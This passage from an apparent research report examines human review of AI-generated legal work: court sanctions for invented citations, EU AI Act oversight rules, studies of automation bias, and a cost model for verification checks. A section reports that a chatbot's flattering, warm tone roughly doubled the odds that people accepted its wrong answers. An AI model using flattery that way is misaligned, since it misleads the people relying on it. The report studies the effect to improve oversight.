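The court also found that the plan would have been inadequate even if the paralegal had checked the additions, because the lawyer never intended to read the cases himself or have another lawyer read them. California's guidance requires a lawyer's review, and an earlier California decision had held that lawyers must read the authorities they cite. A paralegal can and probably should still look up citations, but in addition to the lawyer's review.

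The choice of reviewer also mattered because the lawyer had researched the same issue in the trial court. He had found nothing like the invented quotations, which stated exactly the proposition he wanted, and the judges thought this should have made him suspicious. A paralegal who had not done that research would have had less reason for suspicion.

The lawyer did not withdraw the misstatements in his filing until a few days before oral argument, more than three months after the other side's motion had alerted him to the problem. The court ordered him to pay $1,500. A workflow therefore needs to make someone responsible for correcting errors that come to light after filing.

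In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in a federal court in New York, only AI reviewed defence counsel's brief. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) recounts that he found cases through an internet search, put the brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases cited in the brief did not exist.

Three checks sound safer than one, but only if a later check can catch what an earlier one missed. Most of the AI agents in Liu and colleagues' benchmark found over 80% of invented cases. If each of counsel's three rounds had done that well, independently of the others, the share of invented cases to survive all three would have been

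0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

For 14 to survive at that rate, the first draft would have had to contain about 1,750 invented cases. So the review rounds were either much weaker than the benchmark's agents or prone to the same mistakes as one another. A language model that reviews a brief without looking anything up can judge only whether a citation seems plausible, and repeating the review doesn't change that.

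The lawyer had access to legal research tools through a bar library, but he kept filing false citations after the court warned him, including one in his response to the judge's order to explain the first set. In February 2026 the judge found bad faith and entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a decision on the merits. She found that he either knew his process was highly likely to produce false citations or had avoided finding out. She did not object to AI research as such.

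In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer filed invented material despite the firm's written verification policy. The firm evidently had no effective way to stop a filing that had not been checked. One remedy is to have a second person submit the brief, and only after the signing lawyer has marked each authority as read. A lawyer could still falsely mark an authority as read, but this step would catch a lawyer who forgot to check and would make skipping the check a deliberate act.

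Based on these cases, our lawyer's firm cannot safely skip having a lawyer read the cited opinions after the last edit and before filing. The firm has more freedom over earlier checks, such as whether anyone reviews the search terms or the tool's first summaries.

### Opposing lawyers as a last check

Courts have begun to expect opposing counsel to help catch false citations. In *Dec v. Mullin*, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, admonished the lawyer who had cited the nonexistent cases and said that opposing counsel's failure to notice them "gives us pause". It imposed no formal duty to audit an opponent's brief. In *Flycatcher*, the judge ordered defence counsel to pay $38,877.59 to the attorney who had uncovered and reported the false citations, which gives other lawyers a financial reason to check for them.

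Opposing lawyers have a reason to look for errors, at least those that hurt their client. But they find them after the harm has begun, and readers miss mistakes too. In 2024, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, issued a notice reminding lawyers of their duty of accuracy. The notice cited Rule 6(b)(1)(B), which concerns forms in bankruptcy appeals, when the court apparently meant Rule 46(b)(1)(B), on attorney discipline. *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the mistake stayed on the court's website for more than two years, during which a law firm and another judge repeated it. Nothing suggests that AI was involved. A search for invented authorities would have missed the error because Rule 6 is real, but anyone who opened the rule would have seen the problem.

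### The European Union's approach

The European Union's AI Act puts part of the duty on the companies that make AI systems. Article 14 of the Act covers systems classed as high-risk. Their providers, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

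- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor how it operates;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

These oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. A provider may build them into the system or specify them for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to implement. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

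Article 14 requires that a person be able to check a system's output, but it generally doesn't require that person to examine each output. The main exception is for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces, where two qualified people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Tenth Circuit's rule, by contrast, requires a check of every cited authority in every filing but places no requirements on the companies that sell research tools.

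Few legal uses of AI fall under Article 14. The Act's high-risk list includes systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, along with similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. It doesn't include research tools for lawyers in private practice, so a European colleague of our lawyer could use her tool without triggering Article 14. The Act also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task.

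These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that entered into force in July 2026 delayed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including those in courts, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### The dispute over mandatory review

Supporters of these rules argue that a signature makes one identifiable person responsible, and that people take more care when they must answer for the result. The National Law Review's *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards* (2026) adds that "make a reasonable inquiry" is vague, whereas lawyers and unrepresented people can build a list of specific checks into their work. Reading an authority can also expose errors that stay hidden when someone only asks a chatbot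 to confirm its own answer. *Flycatcher* fits this argument. The article concedes, however, that nobody has shown that such instructions improve compliance.

One objection is that the rules add nothing. In June 2024, the Fifth Circuit rejected a proposed certificate for AI-assisted filings because it considered existing duties sufficient. The National Law Review's article on disclosure rules similarly argues that a lawyer who recklessly files unverified citations already violates Rule 11. It adds that an additional certificate would not deter such a lawyer, and that a court can discover a breach only after receiving the filing. The article cites more than 1,500 American cases of AI hallucinations in three years, over 650 of them in 2026, as evidence that the requirements "are not working".

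Those counts don't show that the rules fail, because they combine courts that have such rules with courts that don't, and we don't know how many false citations people would have filed without the rules. Charlotin, who keeps the database of such cases, believes the number of cases fell this year. Henderson reports that Charlotin credits greater awareness and better models. Sanctions and certificates may have contributed to that awareness, but so may newspaper stories about lawyers caught filing false citations.

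Researchers could run a better test by sampling filings from the Tenth Circuit before and after January 2027, looking up every citation, and comparing the change in citation errors with that in an appeals court without the rule. They would have to check the filings themselves rather than count sanctions, because a new rule may also lead judges to check citations more closely.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared the assumptions of 41 policies that prescribe such oversight with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect. He also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of human oversight makes faulty or controversial tools look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the overseer.

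In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consider a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, even though the company kept its method secret. The court required that judges receive written warnings about the score's limits and barred them from treating it as decisive. These safeguards helped make the tool acceptable, but a judge who reads the warnings still can't tell whether a particular defendant's score is wrong.

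Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan. Williams similarly complains that legal institutions substitute process for evidence.

Green's first criticism applies to some errors in legal research more than others. A lawyer can usually check whether a cited opinion exists and what it says by opening it, which is much easier than judging a prediction about someone's future. The criticism is therefore weak against a rule that requires people to look up citations. It is much stronger for omissions, where a signature can make the check look complete even though the signer had no practical way to notice what was missing.

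His point about shifting responsibility applies to both. In *Miller v. Colorado Department of Revenue*, a federal case from September 2026, a member of the armed forces who represented himself misdescribed some of the real cases he cited and reported one holding as the opposite of the actual outcome. The judge struck the objections that contained the errors and refused to let him file corrected versions, as The National Law Review's *When the Robot Lies* recounts. Misdescribed cases waste a court's time whoever files them. But responsibility can only motivate a careful check if the person is able to do it, and many people without legal training can't read an opinion well enough to know what it decided.

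The penalties can also fall on people who had no part in the check. The Tenth Circuit may treat an issue as waived when a lawyer breaches its rule, so a client could lose a good argument. The National Law Review's article in support of the rule therefore recommends more leniency for isolated mistakes that a lawyer corrects promptly, with harsher sanctions reserved for invented authorities and repeated failures to check.

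## When people accept or override AI output

People who require human review assume that the reviewer will improve the result. Researchers can test this by comparing scores on the same task for the person alone, the AI system alone, and the two together, usually with the person making the final decision.

### Person and AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the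 AI (g = −0.23).

That average covers two opposite results. When the person was better than the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment that the authors describe, the researchers used the same interface and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
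| Spot fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identify birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

For every 100 hotel reviews, people changed four more AI answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. For every 100 bird images, they corrected 17 more answers than they made wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well are also better at judging when to trust the AI, but they didn't test this explanation in their analysis.

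The kind of task mattered too. The pair did worse than the better of the two working alone when people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), and slightly better when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), though there were too few results of the second kind to rule out chance. Legal research involves both kinds of task, since our lawyer has to decide whether a case is still good law and draft the argument.

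Most of the experiments in that review predate today's chatbots. In October 2026 the same team published an update limited to generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), *AutoAnalysis*, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included a score for the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the person alone or the AI alone (g = −0.35).

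AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the update, and the authors checked only 30 papers at each stage. They acknowledge that the agents may have missed studies or copied statistics incorrectly. The exact figures are therefore less certain than they look, but the two reviews share almost no studies and their results agree in direction. The update also found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a firm may gain more from dividing work between a lawyer and the AI than from having the lawyer redo the AI's decisions.

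*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) objects that these experiments gave people little chance to improve. It re-analysed the papers behind the 2024 review and found that most of the experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their answers were right. Human–AI pairs did somewhat better in studies that gave this feedback, although the paper calls the result tentative. The objection is fair, but lawyers often work without such feedback. If our lawyer's tool misses a ruling and nobody else notices, she never learns that she trusted it too much.

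The two reviews undermine the idea that adding a person always makes AI output more accurate, but they do not justify dropping human review. Where the rules require a lawyer to check a filing, a firm cannot rely on the AI alone, so the useful comparison is between a lawyer with AI and a lawyer without it. An average score also treats all errors alike. A reviewer who introduces four minor errors into a brief and removes one invented case has lowered its accuracy score but helped the client.

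### Trials with doctors

In a 2024 trial, 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour, half of them with GPT-4 and half with conventional resources only. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) reports median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

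Later trials found more benefit from AI assistance. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes one in which GPT-4 improved physicians' scores on patient care but made them slower. In another, from 2026, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or the second opinion. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial. All three trials scored the overall quality of the answers, so they don't show how often physicians accepted a wrong suggestion.

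*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) looks at right and wrong advice separately. It had 46 physicians answer 736 questions in total, first unaided and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, a net gain of about 87 right answers. Much depended on whether the physicians thought that a source cited by the model supported its answer:

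| | No supporting source | Supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians adopted right advice | 34% | 77% |
| Physicians resisted wrong advice | 92% | 35% |

The physicians therefore accepted both right and wrong advice more often when they judged that a source supported it. But some may have judged a source supportive because they already agreed with the advice, so the figures don't prove that the citations caused the higher acceptance.

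### When the suggestion is wrong

Automation bias is clearest in experiments where the researchers decide which suggestions are wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating on the standard scale for breast images. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were right, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

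| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The table compares readings made with right suggestions to readings made with wrong ones, and doesn't include unaided readings. Right suggestions may have raised the scores in the middle column, so the drop probably overstates how much wrong suggestions lowered the radiologists' accuracy compared with no suggestion.

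The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of a good medical tool. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the developers tested their own model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. In 12 of those 120 readings, or one in ten, readers adopted the wrong answer and lost accuracy as a result.

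The two studies count different things, which may partly explain why this rate looks much better than the mammography results. The pathology figure includes only errors that made a reader's answer worse. It leaves out wrong AI answers that readers accepted on cases too hard for them to get right without AI. A real model probably fails more often on such cases, whereas the mammography researchers chose which cases had errors.

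Another experiment involved 223 healthcare professionals. As *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) summarises it, right advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while wrong advice pushed accuracy below the level people reached without AI. (The tenfold figure probably refers to odds, because a probability can't rise tenfold if it starts above 10%.)

Less evidence comes from real consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients that compared the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help with the notes of those who did not. Software could not reliably tell the two sets apart, which the researchers take as strong evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's content. This is reassuring about wholesale copying, but the notes could look alike overall even if a few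 physicians had accepted serious mistakes.

### Expertise and confidence

Expertise helps reviewers resist wrong output. The very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to rate a mammogram correctly when the suggestion was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping* likewise reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often.

But experts can also reject advice that would have helped them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which people gave too little weight to AI when it was right. A firm that has only senior lawyers review AI output may therefore catch more errors but lose time because those lawyers redo good work.

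In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 members of the public six difficult factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. They showed a chatbot's answer with each question, and three of the six answers each person saw were wrong. People who said they were familiar with a topic, which is different from knowing it, were more likely to accept a wrong answer about it. People who felt confident in their final answer were less likely to have accepted a wrong answer from the chatbot.

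Participants were poor at guessing where the chatbot would fail. Those who thought a question was too hard for it rejected its answer more often, whether the answer was right or wrong, so they avoided some errors but also rejected some correct answers. In a law office, a general rule to distrust the tool on hard questions could have the same effect, because feeling that a question is hard is not evidence about the tool.

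### After the reviewer has seen a mistake

Some people stop using a tool once they have seen it fail. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey called this algorithm aversion in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In five studies, participants watched a statistical model make forecasts, a person make them, both or neither. They then chose whose future forecasts would determine their payment. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. Participants lost more confidence in the model than in a human forecaster after seeing the same mistake.

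Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). They asked people to make estimates, such as someone's weight from a photograph or how popular a song would become, then gave them advice. People moved their estimates further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from another person.

The two findings are compatible because the experiments put people in different situations. Logg's participants received advice without first watching the algorithm make mistakes, so they had no reason to doubt it. Their preference also weakened when the alternative was their own estimate rather than another person's. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) also argues that reliance depends on recent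 errors and the situation rather than a fixed attitude to algorithms.

On this account, our lawyer would start out fairly willing to accept her tool's advice. She would become less willing after she caught an invented case, especially where she could rely on her own research instead, but errors she missed would not make her more cautious. After catching one, she might also stop using the tool for jobs it does well, such as fetching a known case by name.

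Dietvorst and his colleagues later found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Lawyers can normally edit an AI draft, which may make them more willing to use the tool, but their edits don't necessarily improve the draft.

All these experiments used numerical estimates and forecasts, where a person can see how far off an answer was. It is uncertain how well the results carry over to a legal memo, where one paragraph may be right and the next wrong.

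### Workload, time pressure and stakes

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested whether time pressure leads people to accept more wrong AI output in pathology. It found automation bias, defined as errors that people would have been unlikely to make without the AI, in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them worse by bringing people's answers closer to the AI's wrong ones. The researchers warn that they may have had too few cases to detect a change in frequency.

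*Cognitive reshaping* reports that users are more likely to defer to an AI system when its output is hard to confirm independently. Our lawyer is therefore more likely to accept an unchecked statement about how courts across a state treat her argument than an unchecked citation, even though a mistake in the statement could do more damage.

People may also put in less effort when the tool is good. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2022 experiment in which recruiters with better AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. If lawyers behave the same way, a firm that buys a more accurate tool can't assume the finished work will improve by the same amount.

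There is very little evidence on how the same reviewer would behave if the possible harm were greater. A lawyer who could lose a client's case might check more carefully than a volunteer in an experiment, or she might accept the AI's answer because she is anxious and short of time. In the mammography experiment, no patient depended on the ratings. Yazan's participants earned an extra £0.10 for each right answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks rather than live consultations.

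### A friendly tone

Yazan and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot's manner affects reliance. They randomly assigned each person to a neutral chatbot or a warm one. The warm version gave the same answers but began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional language, and ended by offering to explore the topic further.

When the chatbot's answer was wrong, the warm tone roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with it. This effect was statistically significant, but the plausible range runs from almost no effect to nearly four times the odds. Warmth did not significantly reduce the number of questions people got right. The two results are compatible because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

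This is a single experiment with general knowledge questions. Participants also rated the neutral chatbot as fairly warm, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.7 for the warm version. Legal research tools seldom use emojis, but many write in a polite, assured style, and the experiment doesn't show whether that style has a similar effect.

### Whether people who trust a chatbot check it less

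Yazan's participants could open any website, and a browser extension recorded the addresses they visited. Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult an outside source, whether an ordinary website or another AI tool. Most participants did the same thing for every question. Of the 199, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. The correctness of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on whether they checked it.

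Trust made people more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects cancelled out, so trust had no clear connection with accuracy across all the questions.

By contrast, in a survey of 153 people, most of them students and frequent chatbot users, Pyae found no association between trusting chatbots and double-checking their answers. The correlation was 0.01, where −1 would mean that checking falls in perfect step as trust rises. About two thirds said they double-check information before acting on it, and 37% said they generally trust the answers.

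Pyae's data don't rule out a weak link between trust and checking, and he measured each with only one question. The browser records are better evidence of behaviour than his respondents' reports, although people knew the extension was tracking them. The trust measures also differ slightly between the two studies, because Yazan measured trust after the task, which could already have changed people's answers.

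Neither result is about lawyers, who must check a filing however much they trust the tool. Professional rules may weaken the link between trust and checking, or they may only ensure that people sign the certificate. More checking also doesn't guarantee better answers. In Yazan's experiment, visiting more AI sources was associated with higher accuracy, but visiting more ordinary websites was not. The researchers picked questions on which search results conflict, so a lawyer who opens the official text of an opinion may do much better.

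### Trials of AI in legal work

The legal trials have mostly measured whether AI improves the finished work. The first randomised trial, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), compared law students given GPT-4 with students given no AI. The students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently. The least skilled students gained the most.

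Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two newer kinds of tool, both from 2024. Vincent is a legal research tool that retrieves sources before it answers, and OpenAI's o1-preview is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before answering. Upper-level law students did six tasks, including a client email, a legal memo and the analysis of a complaint. Each student did two tasks with Vincent, two with o1-preview and two without AI, and the researchers randomly assigned tasks to these conditions. *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, from Clio, which sells Vincent, reports a sample of 137 students for the journal version. Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, gives an earlier figure of 127.

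According to Needham, work done with AI was considerably better in four of the six tasks. The gains came mainly in litigation work, and the tools did not improve the one contract that students drafted. The journal article reports that productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five tasks. OpenAI and vLex, which then owned Vincent, supplied their tools free but did not fund the trial.

The researchers also counted invented material in the students' work. The working-paper version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* found about as much in work done with Vincent as in work done without AI. Work done with o1-preview contained more, with 11 instances according to vLex's *Ready for Primetime*. The counts cover only errors that remained after the students' review, so they don't show what share of errors the students caught.

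The third trial is closer to a real check. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, a win without a court trial. Court staff must first verify that the papers meet the legal requirements, for example that the creditor owns the debt. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built at Stanford that marks each requirement as satisfied or not and quotes the relevant passages from the file.

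Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and were randomly assigned to work with or without an AI assistant. Each student reviewed 12 real debt cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were 5.6% more accurate, a gain of 4.9 percentage points, and spent 25.9% less time on each requirement.

The researchers also report results for each of the seven requirements, and their totals show where the gain came from. The case reviews in each group contained 105 defects.

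| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 81 of 105 (77%) | 87 of 105 (83%) |
| False alarm rate | About 11% | About 6% |

Most of the improvement therefore came from fewer false alarms. The catch rate rose because of one requirement, that the creditor must not ask for more than the original complaint did. Students with the assistant found 18 of the 19 defects of this kind, and students without it found 11. On the other six requirements combined, students with the assistant caught 69 of 86 defects, and students without it caught 70. Students with the assistant caught slightly fewer defects on two of those six, the debtor's address and the balance owed, but the differences of one or two cases could easily be chance.

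Contrary to the average result in the meta-analyses, the students with the assistant did at least as well as the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. The differences were small, but the task may suit teamwork because a student can confirm a quoted date much faster than she can find it in the files, which average 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues also suggest that the students and the assistant made different mistakes, so each could correct the other.

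The published results show that students with AI caught more defects overall, but they don't separate the cases in which the assistant was wrong, so it's unclear how often students accepted its errors. The students were also beginners and had more time than court staff, who may have as little as four minutes per case. In a sample of 100 requests, the court had rejected none on these requirements, although six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment. Unaided students were therefore stricter than the court, and the benefit for real staff could be larger or smaller than in the trial.

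### How strong the evidence is

In the table below, "well supported" means several studies agree, "mixed" means results conflict or depend heavily on the setting, and "thin" means only one or two studies are relevant, or none measures the point directly.

| Finding | Evidence | Do practising professionals provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI do better on average than people alone | Well supported | Partly: doctors, along with students and online workers |
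| People with AI do worse on average than the better of the two alone | Well supported, with exceptions when the person is stronger | Partly |
| Wrong suggestions lead reviewers into error | Well supported, but the size varies greatly | Yes, in medicine |
| Experts rely on AI more appropriately | Mixed: they resist more wrong output but may reject more right output | Yes, in medicine and forecasting |
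| People abandon an algorithm after seeing it err | Mixed: shown for forecasts, uncertain for written legal work | Mostly not |
| Time pressure increases overreliance | Thin: worse errors but no more of them | In medicine only |
| Higher stakes make reviewers more careful | Thin | No |
| A warm tone increases agreement with wrong answers | Thin: one experiment | No |
| People who trust a chatbot check it less | Mixed: yes in browser records, no in a survey | No |
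| AI speeds up legal tasks | Well supported | No, law students |
| AI improves the quality of legal work | Mixed: depends on the tool and task | No, law students |
| Lawyers catch most of their tools' errors | Thin: none of the three legal trials measured it | No |

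## Deciding which steps are worth a check

A check takes time on every item reviewed, but it is useful only when the reviewer catches an error. Courts and professional rules require some checks regardless of this tradeoff. For the others, a firm can do a short calculation to weigh the time spent checking against the benefit of catching errors.

### The basic test

The calculation needs six estimates:

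- p, the probability that the output is wrong
- c, the reviewer's catch rate for that kind of error
- L, the loss if the error gets through
- k, the cost of carrying out the check
- f, the reviewer's false alarm rate
- r, the cost of one false alarm, such as the time spent replacing a sound case

A check pays when

p × c × L > k + (1 − p) × f × r

The left side is the average loss that the check prevents. The firm pays k for every check, but false alarms can happen only when the output is right, which has probability 1 − p. Someone still has to correct each error the check catches, so L should be the loss minus the cost of correcting the error now. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) mathematically models a worker who decides whether to use AI and how thoroughly to check its output, and it counts correction as a separate cost.

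### The test applied to one brief

Suppose our lawyer's time costs $400 an hour. She needs 90 seconds to confirm that a citation exists, ten minutes to read enough of an opinion to confirm its holding, and an hour to search separately for missing authority. These figures and those in the table are invented for illustration, and the table assumes no false alarms (f = 0).

| Check | p | c | L | Loss prevented (p × c × L) | Cost (k) |
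|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation exists, in a brief | 2% | 95% | $5,000 | $95 | $10 |
| Citation exists, in a private brainstorming memo | 2% | 95% | $100 | $1.90 | $10 |
| Holding stated correctly, in a brief | 8% | 70% | $5,000 | $280 | $67 |
| No controlling case missing, by a separate search | 10% | 60% | $10,000 | $600 | $400 |

The first three rows are per citation and the last is per brief. Looking up a citation is clearly worthwhile in the brief but not in the memo, although the tool and the error rate are the same. If she later copies a paragraph from the memo into the brief, the loss rises to $5,000 and the lookup becomes worthwhile. A firm that skips the check on memos should therefore mark the citations in them as unchecked.

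The result in the last row depends on how she looks for the missing case. Rereading the draft catches almost no omissions. If it caught 1% of them, an hour of rereading would cost $400 and prevent an average loss of $10. The separate search also costs $400 but prevents an average loss of $600.

The result also depends on whose losses the firm counts. An invented case also wastes the opposing lawyer's and the judge's time, and a lawyer who ignores that will check less than the courts would like. Sanctions make her bear more of the loss. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers still check AI-assisted briefs because they would lose more by skipping the check than by doing it. But invented cases still regularly appear in court filings, so this incentive does not work on everyone. Some lawyers may underestimate p or expect nobody to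 notice.

### When false alarms matter

False alarms matter most when errors are rare, because nearly all the work being checked is correct. The GPT-5 citation checker that Liu and colleagues tested found 84.4% of the errors in their benchmark, where about a quarter of the 4,499 citations were wrong. If the benchmark scores each citation separately, the results imply that the checker also flagged about 40% of the correct citations. At the same rates, a checker given 100 citations with only two errors would flag about 39 correct citations and one or two wrong ones.

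Such a checker could still be worth using. At a 2% error rate, it would prevent an average loss of $84 per citation. If the lawyer clears each false alarm with a $10 lookup, false alarms cost about $4 per citation. But if she trusts the flags and strikes out good authorities, each deletion costs $250 by weakening the argument. False alarms then cost $98 per citation, and the check does more harm than good. The firm should therefore have the lawyer open every flagged case and never delete one because of the flag alone.

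### Deeper checks and second readers

A firm can also choose how thorough a check should be. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* assumes that light checking finds the obvious errors, while deeper checking requires costlier work, such as consulting an expert. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), which models chains of AI agents, derives the rule that a check should move up one level only if the extra cost is no more than the extra errors caught multiplied by the loss from each.

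Suppose our lawyer can skim a database's summary of an opinion for $15 and catch 40% of misstated holdings, or read the opinion itself for $67 and catch 70%. For the brief, she should read the opinion, because that prevents $120 more in expected losses than skimming and costs only $52 more. For an internal memo where a misstated holding would cost $1,000, she should skim, because skimming prevents $32 in expected losses for $15, and reading would prevent only $24 more for the extra $52.

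The agent model also separates the errors a step inherits from the errors it introduces. Checking a step's input cannot prevent the errors that the step introduces, so even a perfect check helps little if most of the errors arise there. For example, verifying case summaries does little to make a brief accurate if the drafting tool then overstates them.

A second reader needs the same calculation, with the error rate that remains after the first. In the brief, 8% of the holdings are wrong and the first reader catches 70% of those, so 2.4% of all the holdings are still wrong. A second reader who also catches 70% prevents

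0.024 × 0.70 × $5,000 = $84

which is more than the $67 cost. But if the second reader shares the first reader's blind spots and catches only 40% of the remaining errors, the benefit falls to $48 and the second reading no longer pays.

A second reader can miss the same errors as the first because both trained at the same firm, or because both looked at the same AI summary before opening the case. Even without such links, the second reader would probably catch a smaller share of the errors they face, because errors that survive a careful reading tend to be the hard ones. A firm that wants a useful second reading should make it differ from the first, for example by having the second reader read the opinion before seeing the draft.

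### When the estimates are uncertain

Most firms don't know p or c. But they can work out how low each would have to fall before the check stopped paying, and then ask whether a value that low is plausible. The break-even values for the brief are:

| Check | Lowest p at which it pays | Lowest c at which it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Citation exists | 0.2% | 10% |
| Holding stated correctly | 1.9% | 17% |
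| Separate search for missing authority | 6.7% | 40% |
| Second reader of holdings | 1.9% of holdings still wrong | 56% |

The citation lookup is clearly worth doing. Each lookup prevents an average loss of $58 even at 1.23%, the lowest rate of invented citations that Liu and colleagues measured for any ChatGPT model, and $312 at the 6.57% they measured for GPT-5.1. Better data would not change the decision. Whether to search for missing authority is a much closer decision, and that check also has the least evidence about error rates. A firm with a limited testing budget would learn more from measuring how often its tool misses a controlling case than from measuring invented citations again.

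Using averages can also give the wrong answer when p and c vary together. Suppose that on half of all legal issues, the easy ones, the tool misses a controlling case 4% of the time and a separate search finds 90% of the missed cases. On the other half, the tool misses a case 16% of the time and the search finds only 30% of the missed cases. p and c still average 10% and 60%, but the search now prevents an average loss of $420 rather than $600. It prevents $360 on easy issues, which is less than it costs, and $480 on hard ones. The lawyer should then do the extra search only on hard issues, if she can tell which those are.

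Underestimating a tool's error rate usually does more damage than overestimating it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks drafts for as long as it seems worthwhile. In its example, an error takes an average of five minutes to find, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to fix if it escapes. Someone who thinks the tool makes a tenth as many errors as it does saves about 12 minutes of working time per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall, after accounting for the time spent fixing escaped errors. Someone who thinks it makes ten times as many loses only about seven minutes to unnecessary checking. The exact figures depend on Lijo's assumption about how quickly people find errors. The asymmetry arises because escaped errors take so long to fix, which is realistic for a court filing but not for a brainstorming memo.

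### Sending only the doubtful output to a person

If some outputs are more likely to be wrong than others, the firm can save money by checking only those. The computer scientist C. K. Chow published the classic rule for this in 1970, for machines that recognise characters. His reject rule is that the machine should decline to answer when its probability of being wrong exceeds the cost of declining divided by the cost of an error. In the running example, the equivalent threshold for a holding is

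k / (c × L) = $67 / (0.70 × $5,000) = 1.9%

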